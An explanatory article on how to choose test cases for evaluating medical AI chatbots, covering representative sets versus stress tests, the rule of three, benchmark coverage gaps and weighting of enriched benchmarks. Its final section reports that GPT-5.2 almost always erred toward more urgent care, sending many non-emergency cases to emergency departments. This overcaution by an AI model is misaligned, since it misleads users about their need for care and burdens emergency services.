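# Choosing test cases for high-stakes AI when experts cannot review everything: lessons from medicine

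## Why a few test cases must stand for millions of conversations

Somebody has to check how an AI system behaves before anyone relies on it for medical advice. Testers usually give it a limited number of test cases, each a situation with a standard for judging the response, and infer from the results how it will handle everything else. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

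Experts can examine very little of what such a system does. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By late July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number above 300 million. The June post also says that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses to date, while health traffic ran to "billions of messages a week". OpenAI gives no exact figure for the traffic. If it was two billion messages, the lowest reading of "billions", and half of them were answers, the physicians' reviews to date would equal about 0.07% of one week's answers. Reading those one billion answers at ten minutes each would occupy more than 80,000 physicians full-time for a year.

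So the evaluator must decide which population the result should apply to, which cases will represent that population, and which responses an expert will review.

The target population is the full set of real uses that the result should cover. Software engineers use a similar idea, the operational profile, which lists the demands on a system and the probability of each. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people who run the same program can meet different failure rates because they ask it for different things. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of question, of how often each kind comes up times how often the system fails on it. Medical training helps mainly with judging how often the system fails. In the United States, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), seven in ten healthcare conversations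 took place outside normal clinic hours, and users in underserved rural communities sent nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week. A physician who writes test cases from memories of a daytime city clinic will probably leave out many of these conversations.

Evaluators can choose cases at random, by an expert's sense of what goes wrong, or by a plan that gives each medical specialty its share. The method limits what they can conclude. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of an existing health benchmark (a fixed set of test cases that many people reuse), has 80 cases chosen from 300 candidates sorted by specialty group. *JHealthBench-L* states in its limitations section that the cases are not a probability sample and cannot be used to estimate population-level proportions.

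Experts' time is also limited. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes a typical compromise. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random within set quotas for clinicians to review, and had 89 complete reviews when they ran the analysis. Clinicians checked none of the Chinese-language part of the benchmark because not all of the reviewers could read Chinese.

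For the remaining responses, evaluators mostly use an automatic grader, a language model that scores responses in place of a human expert. It usually applies a rubric, normally written by experts, that lists what a response should and should not contain. For a simple urinary infection, the rubric might include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and count an opioid prescription as an error. Graders are cheap, but their agreement with physicians varies. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders with clinicians, in which even the best grader matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a grader against physicians separately on every criterion. Evaluators can also use physicians' grades on a small sample to correct the automatic grades on the rest, as in a guideline-based project with 3,200 generated cases and 200 for physicians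 to grade.

### Representative sets and stress tests

A representative set has the same mix of cases as the target population, so the system's failure rate on the set estimates its failure rate in that population. A stress test collects cases where failure is likely or would be serious, even if they are rare in real use, and can show that a system is capable of failing. Zhao compares a representative set to a driving examination, where the examiner wants to know how the candidate drives under roughly normal conditions, and a stress test to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres.

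Medical regulators knew the distinction well before chatbots. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It describes a stress test as a study with more challenging cases than routine practice brings, though still cases for which the device is intended. It warns that this enrichment biases the results.

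An invented example shows why one score cannot serve both purposes. Suppose a health chatbot receives 10,000 questions a week, and 100 of them come from people with a hidden emergency, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion. Two systems are candidates for the work.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to 9,900 ordinary questions | 99 (1%) | 198 (2%) |
| Bad answers to 100 hidden emergencies | 50 (50%) | 5 (5%) |
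| Failure rate over all questions | 1.49% | 2.03% |

On a large representative set, A wins. On a stress test made only of hidden emergencies, B wins by a factor of ten, and most people would rather have B answer their parents' questions. Pooling the two kinds of case half and half gives 25.5% for A and 3.5% for B, but no real population has that mix. A small representative set may miss the problem, because 200 random questions contain two hidden emergencies on average, and about one time in seven they contain none.

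The evaluator can partly solve this by testing many emergencies and then weighting the results by how often each kind of question really occurs, here 1% for the emergencies and 99% for the rest, which brings back the 1.49%. Zhao calls this technique importance sampling, and the evaluation of Germany's 116117 patient service used weights to let 514 cases stand for 3.2 million assessments. But the weights have to be right. If hidden emergencies make up 3% of questions instead of 1%, A's overall failure rate rises to 2.47% and B's only to 2.09%, so B now ranks ahead of A even though neither system has changed.

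Failure counts from a stress test are just as hard to convert into rates. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a team that finds a hundred ways to make a medical chatbot fail learns a lot about the chatbot, but not how many patients will encounter any of those failures.

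Developers of stress tests often warn that failure rates on these tests are not everyday error rates. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 hard cases from real patients, instructs readers never to interpret its failure rates that way. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives the same warning about a test set it built around conversations its existing models had handled badly. Such a set can also make a new model score better than the old one even if both fail equally often in real use, because it contains the old model's failures and not the new one's. The FDA advises against choosing test cases based on the device's own performance.

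Good averages can also mislead. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI advice tool in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those. Follow-up found no patient who had been hurt by it. The 99% figure measured agreement with guidelines, which evidently does not rule out harmful advice.

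### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on n cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent random draws from the target population, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

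According to what statisticians call the rule of three, if n patients have been treated without an adverse event, and n is above 30, the risk may still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a system has no failures in 520 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

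Used in reverse, the rule gives the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The case numbers below come from Kaur, and the hours assume that a physician spends ten minutes on each response.

| True failure rate | Cases needed | Physician hours | Failures per billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 50 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 500 | 1 million |
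| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 50,000 | 10,000 |

To detect a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, the evaluator needs about 3,000 cases and 500 hours of physicians' time. Many teams could pay for that, but not for the review in the bottom row, where the failure occurs once in 100,000 uses. A service with a billion responses a week would produce 10,000 of those rarer failures in that time.

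Even 3,000 cases can reveal a rare failure without measuring its rate precisely. If exactly one of them fails, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 120,000 to one in 540. Comparing two systems takes even more cases. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that one model has half another's 1% failure rate requires about 3,700 cases for each model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) conclude that expert review of samples cannot systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most for safety, and that manual review cannot keep up with new models.

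Automatic grading allows more conversations to be checked, but very rare behaviour remains hard to measure. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying recent user conversations with a new model and grading the answers automatically. The work drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages and still relies on stress tests for such cases.

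All of this assumes that cases are drawn independently and at random, which is seldom true of test sets. A test with no failures supports a bound only for the population that supplied the cases. If an evaluator draws 3,000 questions from adults who write fluent English in the daytime, the rule gives no bound for frightened parents typing in a second language at night. The true failure rate among those parents could be 50%, and the test result would be the same. Kaur argues formally that without some assumption linking the test cases to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in real use.

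Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 cases are really 300 patients, each described in ten wordings. If the system handles one wording well, it will probably handle the other nine well too. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 cases are equivalent to roughly 1,600 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 550, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 180.

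A grader that overlooks failures causes a similar problem. If it catches only half of them, the evaluator needs twice as many cases, and will not know this unless physicians have checked the grader's work.

### What takes the place of real patients

Random samples of real conversations would solve much of this problem, but most evaluators cannot get them. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts how hospitals, clinics and insurers disclose records that identify a patient. European data protection law puts health data in a special category, which organisations may use only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. What people type into a consumer chatbot often falls outside HIPAA, but it is still private, and the company that holds it usually cannot share it. AI companies have these conversations, but Wu and colleagues note that privacy and governance barriers limit the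 companies' access to clinical data, such as hospital records.

User consent makes some of this material available but also skews the sample. OpenAI's replay method used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well it stands in for private traffic. Failure rates estimated from about 100,000 WildChat conversations came within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average, which was closer than they had reason to expect. However, they tracked failures such as lying about tools or producing forbidden content, not wrong medical advice. They had also expected people who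 volunteer their chats to hold back the sensitive ones, which could make up a large share of medical conversations.

When evaluators cannot get real conversations, they write their own test cases. The most common form is the vignette, a short written description of a patient and the problem, which the system answers in a single response. To test a whole conversation, an evaluator can write a persona that specifies who the user is, what they know and how they communicate. A second language model then acts as this simulated patient, answering questions and perhaps not mentioning a symptom such as chest pain until asked.

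Synthetic data is the broader term for records or conversations that are either invented or altered from real ones until they no longer belong to any real patient. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians started from real requests for specialist advice and changed exact ages, laboratory values and medication lists until no case matched an actual person, while trying to keep the medical problem intact.

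## What six public health benchmarks contain and leave out

An evaluator who has no real conversations can also reuse a public benchmark. This saves work, but the score applies to the mix of questions the benchmark's makers collected, and they rarely report that mix. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) counts what six widely cited benchmarks of consumer health questions contain. The four researchers, all at Apple, compare a benchmark whose contents have not been counted to a clinical trial published without its inclusion criteria.

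### Profiling 18,707 queries

They began with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that appeared to come from health professionals. Almost all of the removed queries were in HealthBench, a set of simulated conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The remaining 18,707 queries come from very different sources.

| Benchmark | Material | Queries | Median words | About managing a condition | With laboratory results |
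|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Search-engine questions | 3,173 | 7 | 0.8% | 0% |
| MashQA (test part) | Search-engine questions | 3,490 | 8 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| MedRedQA (test part) | Posts to a forum where physicians answer | 5,081 | 150 | 11.0% | 17.7% |
| HealthBench | Simulated conversations with an AI | 3,692 | 16 | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Google Fitbit, sleep | Wearable data | 1,521 | 659 | 0% | 0% |
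| Google Fitbit, fitness | Wearable data | 1,750 | 414 | 0% | 0% |

To compare the six benchmarks, Rajkomar and colleagues wrote a "query profile" with 16 fields in three groups. The context fields include the patient's age group, the language, the amount of detail, and whether the query contains measurements such as laboratory values. The topic fields cover the body system, the medical specialty and any important conditions. The intent fields give the person's goal, in nine main categories, and how risky the situation seems.

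In an invented example, a user asks, "My mother is 78 and on warfarin. Her blood test says INR 4.5. Should she skip tonight's tablet?" The query's profile would list an older adult, a single question, a laboratory result and high risk. The main intent could be to ask about medication or to interpret a test result, and two sensible people might well choose differently.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled in the fields for the four text benchmarks, and a simple program with fixed rules filled them in for the wearable data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then tagged HealthBench a second time. The two models agreed on 90.0% of tags on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on 98.6% of tags for age group, 83.7% for main intent, and 73.3% for the finer subdivision of intent.

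Two models can make the same mistake, so two physicians also reviewed tags for 80 HealthBench queries. The models had disagreed on at least one of three fields for half of these queries. The physicians rated how reasonable each tag was from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it. They gave GPT-5.2's tags a 4 or 5 about 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians judged labels they were shown instead of assigning their own. They rated risk, intent and topic area, but not age group, laboratory results or mentions of self-harm, and three of the four gaps below depend on these unchecked labels. All 80 queries also came from HealthBench, while most of the laboratory results and crisis queries are in forum posts. Still, only very large tagging errors would change the broad picture. If GPT-5.2 had missed half of all queries about suicide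 and self-harm, their true share would be about 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

### The four gaps

Rajkomar and colleagues describe the first gap as demographic. Children are mentioned in 6.4% of queries and people over 65 in 4.6%, although Americans over 65 visit a doctor's office about three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. Some diseases are also nearly absent. Malaria appears in 39 queries and tuberculosis in 25.

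The second gap is in long-term care. Only 5.5% of queries are about managing a condition and 2.7% about prevention, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of US office visits and prevention for 23%. New symptoms account for about 24% of both queries and visits.

Third, few queries contain the documents that patients now receive through online portals. Laboratory results appear in 5.2%, imaging reports in 3.8%, and text copied straight from a medical record in 0.6%, or 110 queries.

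The last gap concerns people in crisis. Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 queries and self-harm in 36, together less than 0.7% of the collection. Forum posts account for 93 of these 109 mentions and HealthBench for 14. At most five queries that mention either topic have more than one turn, although a person in crisis would normally have a back-and-forth conversation with a chatbot. Such conversations are also much harder to design as tests.

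These percentages depend heavily on which datasets are pooled. Nobody runs the six benchmarks as one test, and laboratory results appear in 17.7% of MedRedQA cases but in none from HealthSearchQA. The wearable dataset distorts the totals most. Its 3,271 queries come from 857 invented cases, each expanded into three or five prompts, and the tagging program labelled every query as low-risk wellness advice. Without this dataset, the share of queries about managing a condition rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, and the share with laboratory results rises from 5.2% to 6.4%. The share that mentions someone over 65 falls from 4.6% to 1.3%, because the wearable cases state the person's age and most other queries do not.

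This is also the main problem with the age gap. The tables label the 89% majority "Adult (age unspecified)", but people who type seven words into a search engine seldom give an age, and some of them are surely 80 or asking about a toddler. So the 11% is the share of queries that reveal a young or old patient, which could be well below the share that concern one. There is still a gap, because a query with no age can test whether a system asks for it, but not whether the system would lower a dose for a frail 85-year-old who does mention their age.

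### Clinic visits or chatbot conversations

The comparison with office visits assumes that people take the same problems to a chatbot as to a doctor, which seems doubtful. Many people with high blood pressure see a doctor because they need a prescription or a check-up, which a chatbot cannot provide. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic figures are only an approximate comparison.

A better comparison would be with what people really ask. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's general chatbot from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. A language model reduced each conversation to a short anonymous summary and sorted it by purpose. Rajkomar and colleagues cite this study in their introduction but do not compare the benchmarks with it. The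 table makes that comparison as far as the categories allow.

| Purpose | Six benchmarks | Copilot | US office visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about health topics | 29.3% | 40.7% | – |
| Symptoms | 24.2% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Managing a condition | 5.5% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | – | 23% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 20.8% | 9.0% | – |
| Research and academic work | 1.1% | 11.6% | – |
| Finding care, insurance and paperwork | 2.1% | 15.6% | – |

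Against Copilot, the sevenfold shortage of chronic care mostly vanishes. It may even be a surplus, since Copilot's 8.0% includes questions about medication, which the Apple team counted separately and found in another 9.0% of benchmark queries. Test results look similar. Explanations of laboratory or imaging results make up 12.8% of Copilot's symptom category, or about 1.4% of all its health conversations, and 4.8% of benchmark queries ask about tests. (The Copilot figure is a minimum, because Costa-Gomes and colleagues list only the five largest topics in each category.)

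The largest shortage, which Rajkomar and colleagues do not count among their four, is of questions about forms, insurance and finding a doctor. People ask Copilot for this kind of help in nearly one health conversation in six, but the benchmarks hardly test it. A wrong answer about which clinic is open or what a policy covers can delay treatment, even though such questions sound harmless. The shortage of academic questions is less meaningful, partly because the Apple team had removed queries from professionals.

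The Copilot data also have weaknesses. They come from January, when New Year's resolutions probably increase the share of fitness questions. The classifier filed ambiguous queries, such as one about the side effects of metformin, as general information even if the user was taking the drug. The mix of queries also varies by device. Research and paperwork are among the most common purposes on desktop computers, while on phones symptoms are second only to general information. A company testing a phone app would therefore need a different representative set from one testing a desktop assistant. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also don't report the patient's age or the number of suicidal users, so we can't use their data to settle the first or last gap.

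Clinic visits show where a lot of serious illness is, and therefore where bad advice could do the most damage, even if people rarely ask a chatbot about it. That may be a reason to write more cases about those illnesses for a stress test, but it is not a reason to change the mix of a representative set.

### How many cases are enough

Rajkomar and colleagues say that they show missing evidence and do not claim that systems perform worse in the neglected categories. But their statement that current benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence for these categories at all" is too strong, because a small share of a large collection can still contain many cases. The collection includes 1,037 queries about managing a condition. If a system answered all of them without a serious error, and they were independent random draws, the rule of three would put its rate of serious errors below 0.3%.

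The same calculation for the 110 queries with text from medical records gives a much less reassuring upper bound of 2.7%. HealthBench has nine queries that mention suicidal thoughts, which is too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28%. A chatbot that mishandles more than a quarter of such queries in practice could still handle all nine correctly.

The crisis gap is by far the most serious of the four, and making the benchmarks more representative would not close it. If suicidal thoughts came up in 0.5% of real health conversations, a representative set of 5,000 conversations would include about 25 that mention them. An evaluator who wants several hundred has to search for them specifically.

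### HealthBench Professional and its difficult cases

Of the six benchmarks, HealthBench comes closest to the way people use a chatbot, although 59% of its consumer queries consist of a single message. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, describes it as mostly patient-facing and found it among the hardest of the suite's open-ended tests. It has since become less useful for ranking models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that screened 388 medical benchmarks, tried HealthBench on eight recent models and dropped it because their scores were too close together, which left the project with no benchmark for patients and the public. Choosing benchmarks for their ability to rank models can therefore exclude the ones that resemble ordinary use, even though a test on which all models score alike can still show how often they fail.

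*InclusionMed* kept HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 to test AI on clinicians' work. It has 525 cases: 236 consultations about patient care, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics, which then went through several stages of physician review. OpenAI chose the 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, favoring hard ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third came from red teaming, in which doctors tried to make the models fail, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

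ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, scored 59.0 on this benchmark. For each case, the grader adds up the rubric points a response has earned and divides the total by the maximum, so a sound answer that leaves out two desirable details loses points. The score therefore does not mean that the chatbot fails 41% of the time. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, which presumably does not mean that they fail most of their patients.

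The score also depends on choices that have little to do with medicine. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company TietAI's system, which passes each question through several specialised AI agents. The benchmark deducts points for long answers. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with OpenAI's grader but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with a Google model as grader. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question, and a common testing program sends the system only the last message. Sending the whole conversation raised the system's score by five or six points.

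Even a plain count of failures would be misleading, because the benchmark is enriched with difficult cases. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 269 difficult cases and 256 typical ones, so 51% of the benchmark is difficult. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer in 2% of typical cases and 20% of difficult ones. It would fail in 11.2% of the benchmark cases, but in only 4.7% of the original conversations if 15% of those conversations were difficult.

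Weighting can undo this, as with the hidden emergencies, if the evaluator knows how the cases were selected. A case i that had a probability πᵢ of entering the benchmark gets a weight of 1/πᵢ. With yᵢ as the result on case i, the estimated average for the pool is

Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/πᵢ).

The published factor of 3.5 is almost enough to work out these probabilities, but it could mean two things. If each difficult conversation was 3.5 times as likely to be selected as a typical one, then about 23% of the pool was difficult, and each difficult case in the benchmark represents about 13 conversations in the pool, while each typical case represents about 45. If instead the share of difficult cases is 3.5 times as high in the benchmark as in the pool, then about 15% of the pool was difficult. Both interpretations assume that the 269 cases are the "hardest conversations" to which the factor applies,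 and that only difficulty affected selection.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco published separate scores on typical and difficult cases for two versions of their system, so the conversion can be tried on them. With the Google grader, the earlier version scored 76.4 on typical cases and 56.1 on difficult ones, and the later version scored 73.8 and 61.9.

| Mix of cases | Share difficult | Earlier version | Later version |
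|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as published | 51% | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Pool, first reading | 23% | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| Pool, second reading | 15% | 73.4 | 72.1 |

The later version scores higher on the benchmark but lower on either estimate of the pool. It is the better system only where more than about 31% of cases are difficult. Cruz and Rey-Blanco note that the differences between the versions in each group could be due to chance, so nobody should choose between them on this basis. But a developer who tunes a system against an enriched benchmark could easily make it slightly worse for most users without noticing. Because weighting makes the typical cases count for so much more, the 525 cases give only about as much information as 340 to 400 equally weighted ones.

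The conversion recovers only the mix of the 15,079 conversations, which physicians wrote for OpenAI and which may differ from what clinicians ask on a working day. The red-team cases, 191 by Cruz and Rey-Blanco's count, are a harder problem. Doctors invented them to trap a model and did not draw them from any population, so no πᵢ connects them to ordinary use. Anyone estimating performance in everyday practice would have to leave these cases out and report them separately.

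OpenAI also tested the product in conditions closer to everyday use. Before the launch, physician advisers tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 responses fell short of that standard. The 99.6% is compatible with the product's score of 59.0, because that score is a share of rubric points on mostly hard cases, while the advisers made yes-or-no judgements on routine ones. The advisers' ratings are also limited as evidence, because these physicians are probably more careful users than most, and they would not always notice a wrong answer in the middle of a shift.

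Enriched sets are better for finding where systems are weak. *InclusionMed* broke down the HealthBench Professional results of ten leading models by specialty. The median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 58.2 in internal medicine, but 49.9 in paediatrics and 49.4 in psychiatry. Children and people in mental distress are also among the groups that Rajkomar and colleagues found neglected. Their study could not show whether systems do worse for these groups, and these scores are some evidence that they do. The evidence is weak because the questions come from clinicians and the psychiatric cases may include more traps. Scores in psychiatry also ranged from 23.0 for Qwen3.8 Max to 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. In some fields the benchmark has too few cases for any such comparison, with 28 in paediatrics, 13 in urology and seven in primary care by Cruz and Rey-Blanco's count.

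## Berlin: test cases taken from patients' own posts

Physicians wrote the cases in HealthBench Professional, and clinicians were writing test cases for medical advice software long before chatbots arrived. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) set the pattern for such tests. It tested 23 symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask about a person's complaints and suggest a diagnosis or a next step. The 45 vignettes came from textbooks and other medical resources, and were split evenly between patients who needed emergency care, patients who needed an ordinary appointment, and people who could look after themselves at home. The symptom checkers gave the right triage advice in 57% of evaluations overall, in 80% of those for emergencies and in 33% of those for self-care cases.

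Other researchers kept reusing these cases. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of triage accuracy. Nine of the 18 studies that followed Semigran's used the 45 vignettes or a set adapted from them, first to test more symptom checkers, then to test laypeople and language models. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) still included all 45 in its benchmark.

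One vignette, about a man with a swollen eye, reports tenderness and redness near the edge of the lower lid and an otherwise normal examination, which he could hardly have established himself. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (2024) used only cases with examination or laboratory findings, and this excluded just 12 of the 45 vignettes. Yet the vignettes also omit details that symptom checkers ask for, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was, so two physicians had to add them for *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022).

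Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022) object in *Online Symptom Checkers* that clinicians who write test cases describe symptoms differently from patients and tend to imagine textbook presentations. Some of the cases also involve complaints that are unlikely to send anyone to a symptom checker, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which people recognise after the first time. It is also implausible that a third of the people who use these tools need an ambulance, as a third of the patients in the test cases do.

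### Brunswik's representative design

A group at the Technische Universität Berlin looked for a remedy in the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In *Representative Design*, his student Hammond (1998) summarises Brunswik's principle that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances and objects they have sampled. Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they recruited hundreds of people to judge a stranger's character but used only one stranger, and then drew conclusions about how well people judge strangers in general.

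Brunswik's own alternative was laborious. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his 1944 experiment on how people perceive size. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask how big the object in front of her was. The 180 interruptions gave Brunswik a sample of the things she actually looked at.

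Experimenters usually prefer to vary one feature at a time or to test every combination equally often. This makes causes easier to isolate, but it breaks the links that features have outside the laboratory. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chest pain with shortness of breath. These symptoms most likely mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. An evaluator who copies one vignette and changes only the age gets as many old patients as young ones.

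Suppose, to simplify, that only the older patients need an ambulance and nine in ten real users with these symptoms are young. A system that recommends an ambulance for everyone would be right in 50% of the evaluator's cases and 10% of real ones. The balanced set is still better for testing whether the system takes age into account at all.

### From 8,794 posts to 45 cases

Kopka and colleagues wanted their findings to apply to laypeople with new symptoms who are deciding whether and where to get care. They found such people on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer to answer medical questions. They call the procedure RepVig, short for representative vignettes.

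1. They downloaded every new post from 16 to 29 June 2023, 8,794 in all. They removed 858 duplicates and every post longer than 1,000 characters, which left 5,388.
2. They set quotas for 14 symptom groups, using an earlier study of what people enter into a symptom checker. Musculoskeletal pain, gynaecological problems and "other pain" got five cases each, lumps and tumours four, and chest pain and headache one each.
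3. A program drew posts at random, one at a time, and a researcher either assigned each to its quota or rejected it. Reasons for rejection included general questions, a necessary photograph, laboratory values, an existing diagnosis or earlier consultation for the same symptoms, too little detail, and symptoms of another person, unless that person was an infant.
4. They stopped when every quota was full. By then they had read 526 posts, rejected 423 under these rules and another 58 because the quota was full, and kept 45.
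5. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the patients' wording alone, since any edit might disturb the natural links between the details.
6. Two licensed physicians independently rated each case as an emergency, a non-emergency or suitable for self-care, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

Brunswik called using quotas "canvassing" and considered it a primitive way to cover an environment. Here the quotas correct for the forum's mix of complaints, which may differ from that of symptom checker users, but they don't correct for differences in age or sex.

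The rules excluded four in five of the posts that the researchers read, so the set represents a narrow slice of the forum. Most of the rules make sense for the stated purpose, but they remove posts about chronic illness, posts about test results and posts from parents asking about a sick six-year-old. These are among the things that Rajkomar and colleagues found scarce in the public benchmarks.

### Why the scores went up

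Kopka and colleagues then compared the new cases with Semigran's. For the new cases, they collected 3,960 ratings from 198 American laypeople, had two students without medical training enter the cases into 12 symptom checkers, and tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For Semigran's cases, they used existing data on laypeople and symptom checkers and ran new tests only on the language models.

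The differences are given as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and a ratio of 2 means these odds doubled with the new cases. For accuracy, the ratio was 2.00 for symptom checkers and 1.52 for language models, while laypeople showed no significant difference. For safe advice, it was 1.84 for laypeople and 3.41 for language models. Mistakes by laypeople and language models were also more likely to be overtriage with the new cases, with ratios of 2.10 and 2.66. For symptom checkers, the results on safety and overtriage depended on which student had typed in the cases.

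The patients' own words may not be the only reason for all this, because the new set also has a different mix of urgency. Semigran's set has 15 cases at each level, while the Berlin set has two emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases. Accuracy was published for each level, so we can calculate what it would have been on the old vignettes with the new mix.

| Average accuracy | Old set | Old set, reweighted to the new mix | New set |
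|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

The mix of cases explains almost all of the language models' improvement. They did well on non-emergencies in both sets, and the new set has twice as many. The mix also raises the share of errors that are overtriage, because a mistake on an emergency can only be undertriage and the new set has two emergencies instead of 15.

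For symptom checkers, the mix of cases accounts for about three of the 19 points. The wording may account for some of the rest, but the old scores date from 2020, and the apps could have improved by the winter of 2023–24. The new scoring was also more generous because an app got credit if either student obtained the right answer, whereas only one person had entered the old vignettes.

The rankings of the apps changed a great deal. Drugs.com fell from first place to joint seventh, while Everyday Health and Symptomate rose from joint eleventh to joint third. Across the 12 apps, the correlation between the old and new rankings is about −0.3, which with so few apps is compatible with no relationship. The ranking on Semigran's vignettes would have been little help to anyone choosing an app, although some of the apps may have changed in the meantime. Among the language models, GPT-4 came first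 on both sets and Llama 2 rose from fifth to second, but only about three cases separated the best model from the worst on the new set.

### Twenty-two versions of ChatGPT

Those language models are long out of date. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran the same 45 cases through 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, ten times each. The most accurate was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, at 74%. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and 216 of those recommended more urgent care than the case needed. It almost never advised staying at home, and it sent the patient to an emergency department in nearly 90 of its 300 answers about non-emergencies.

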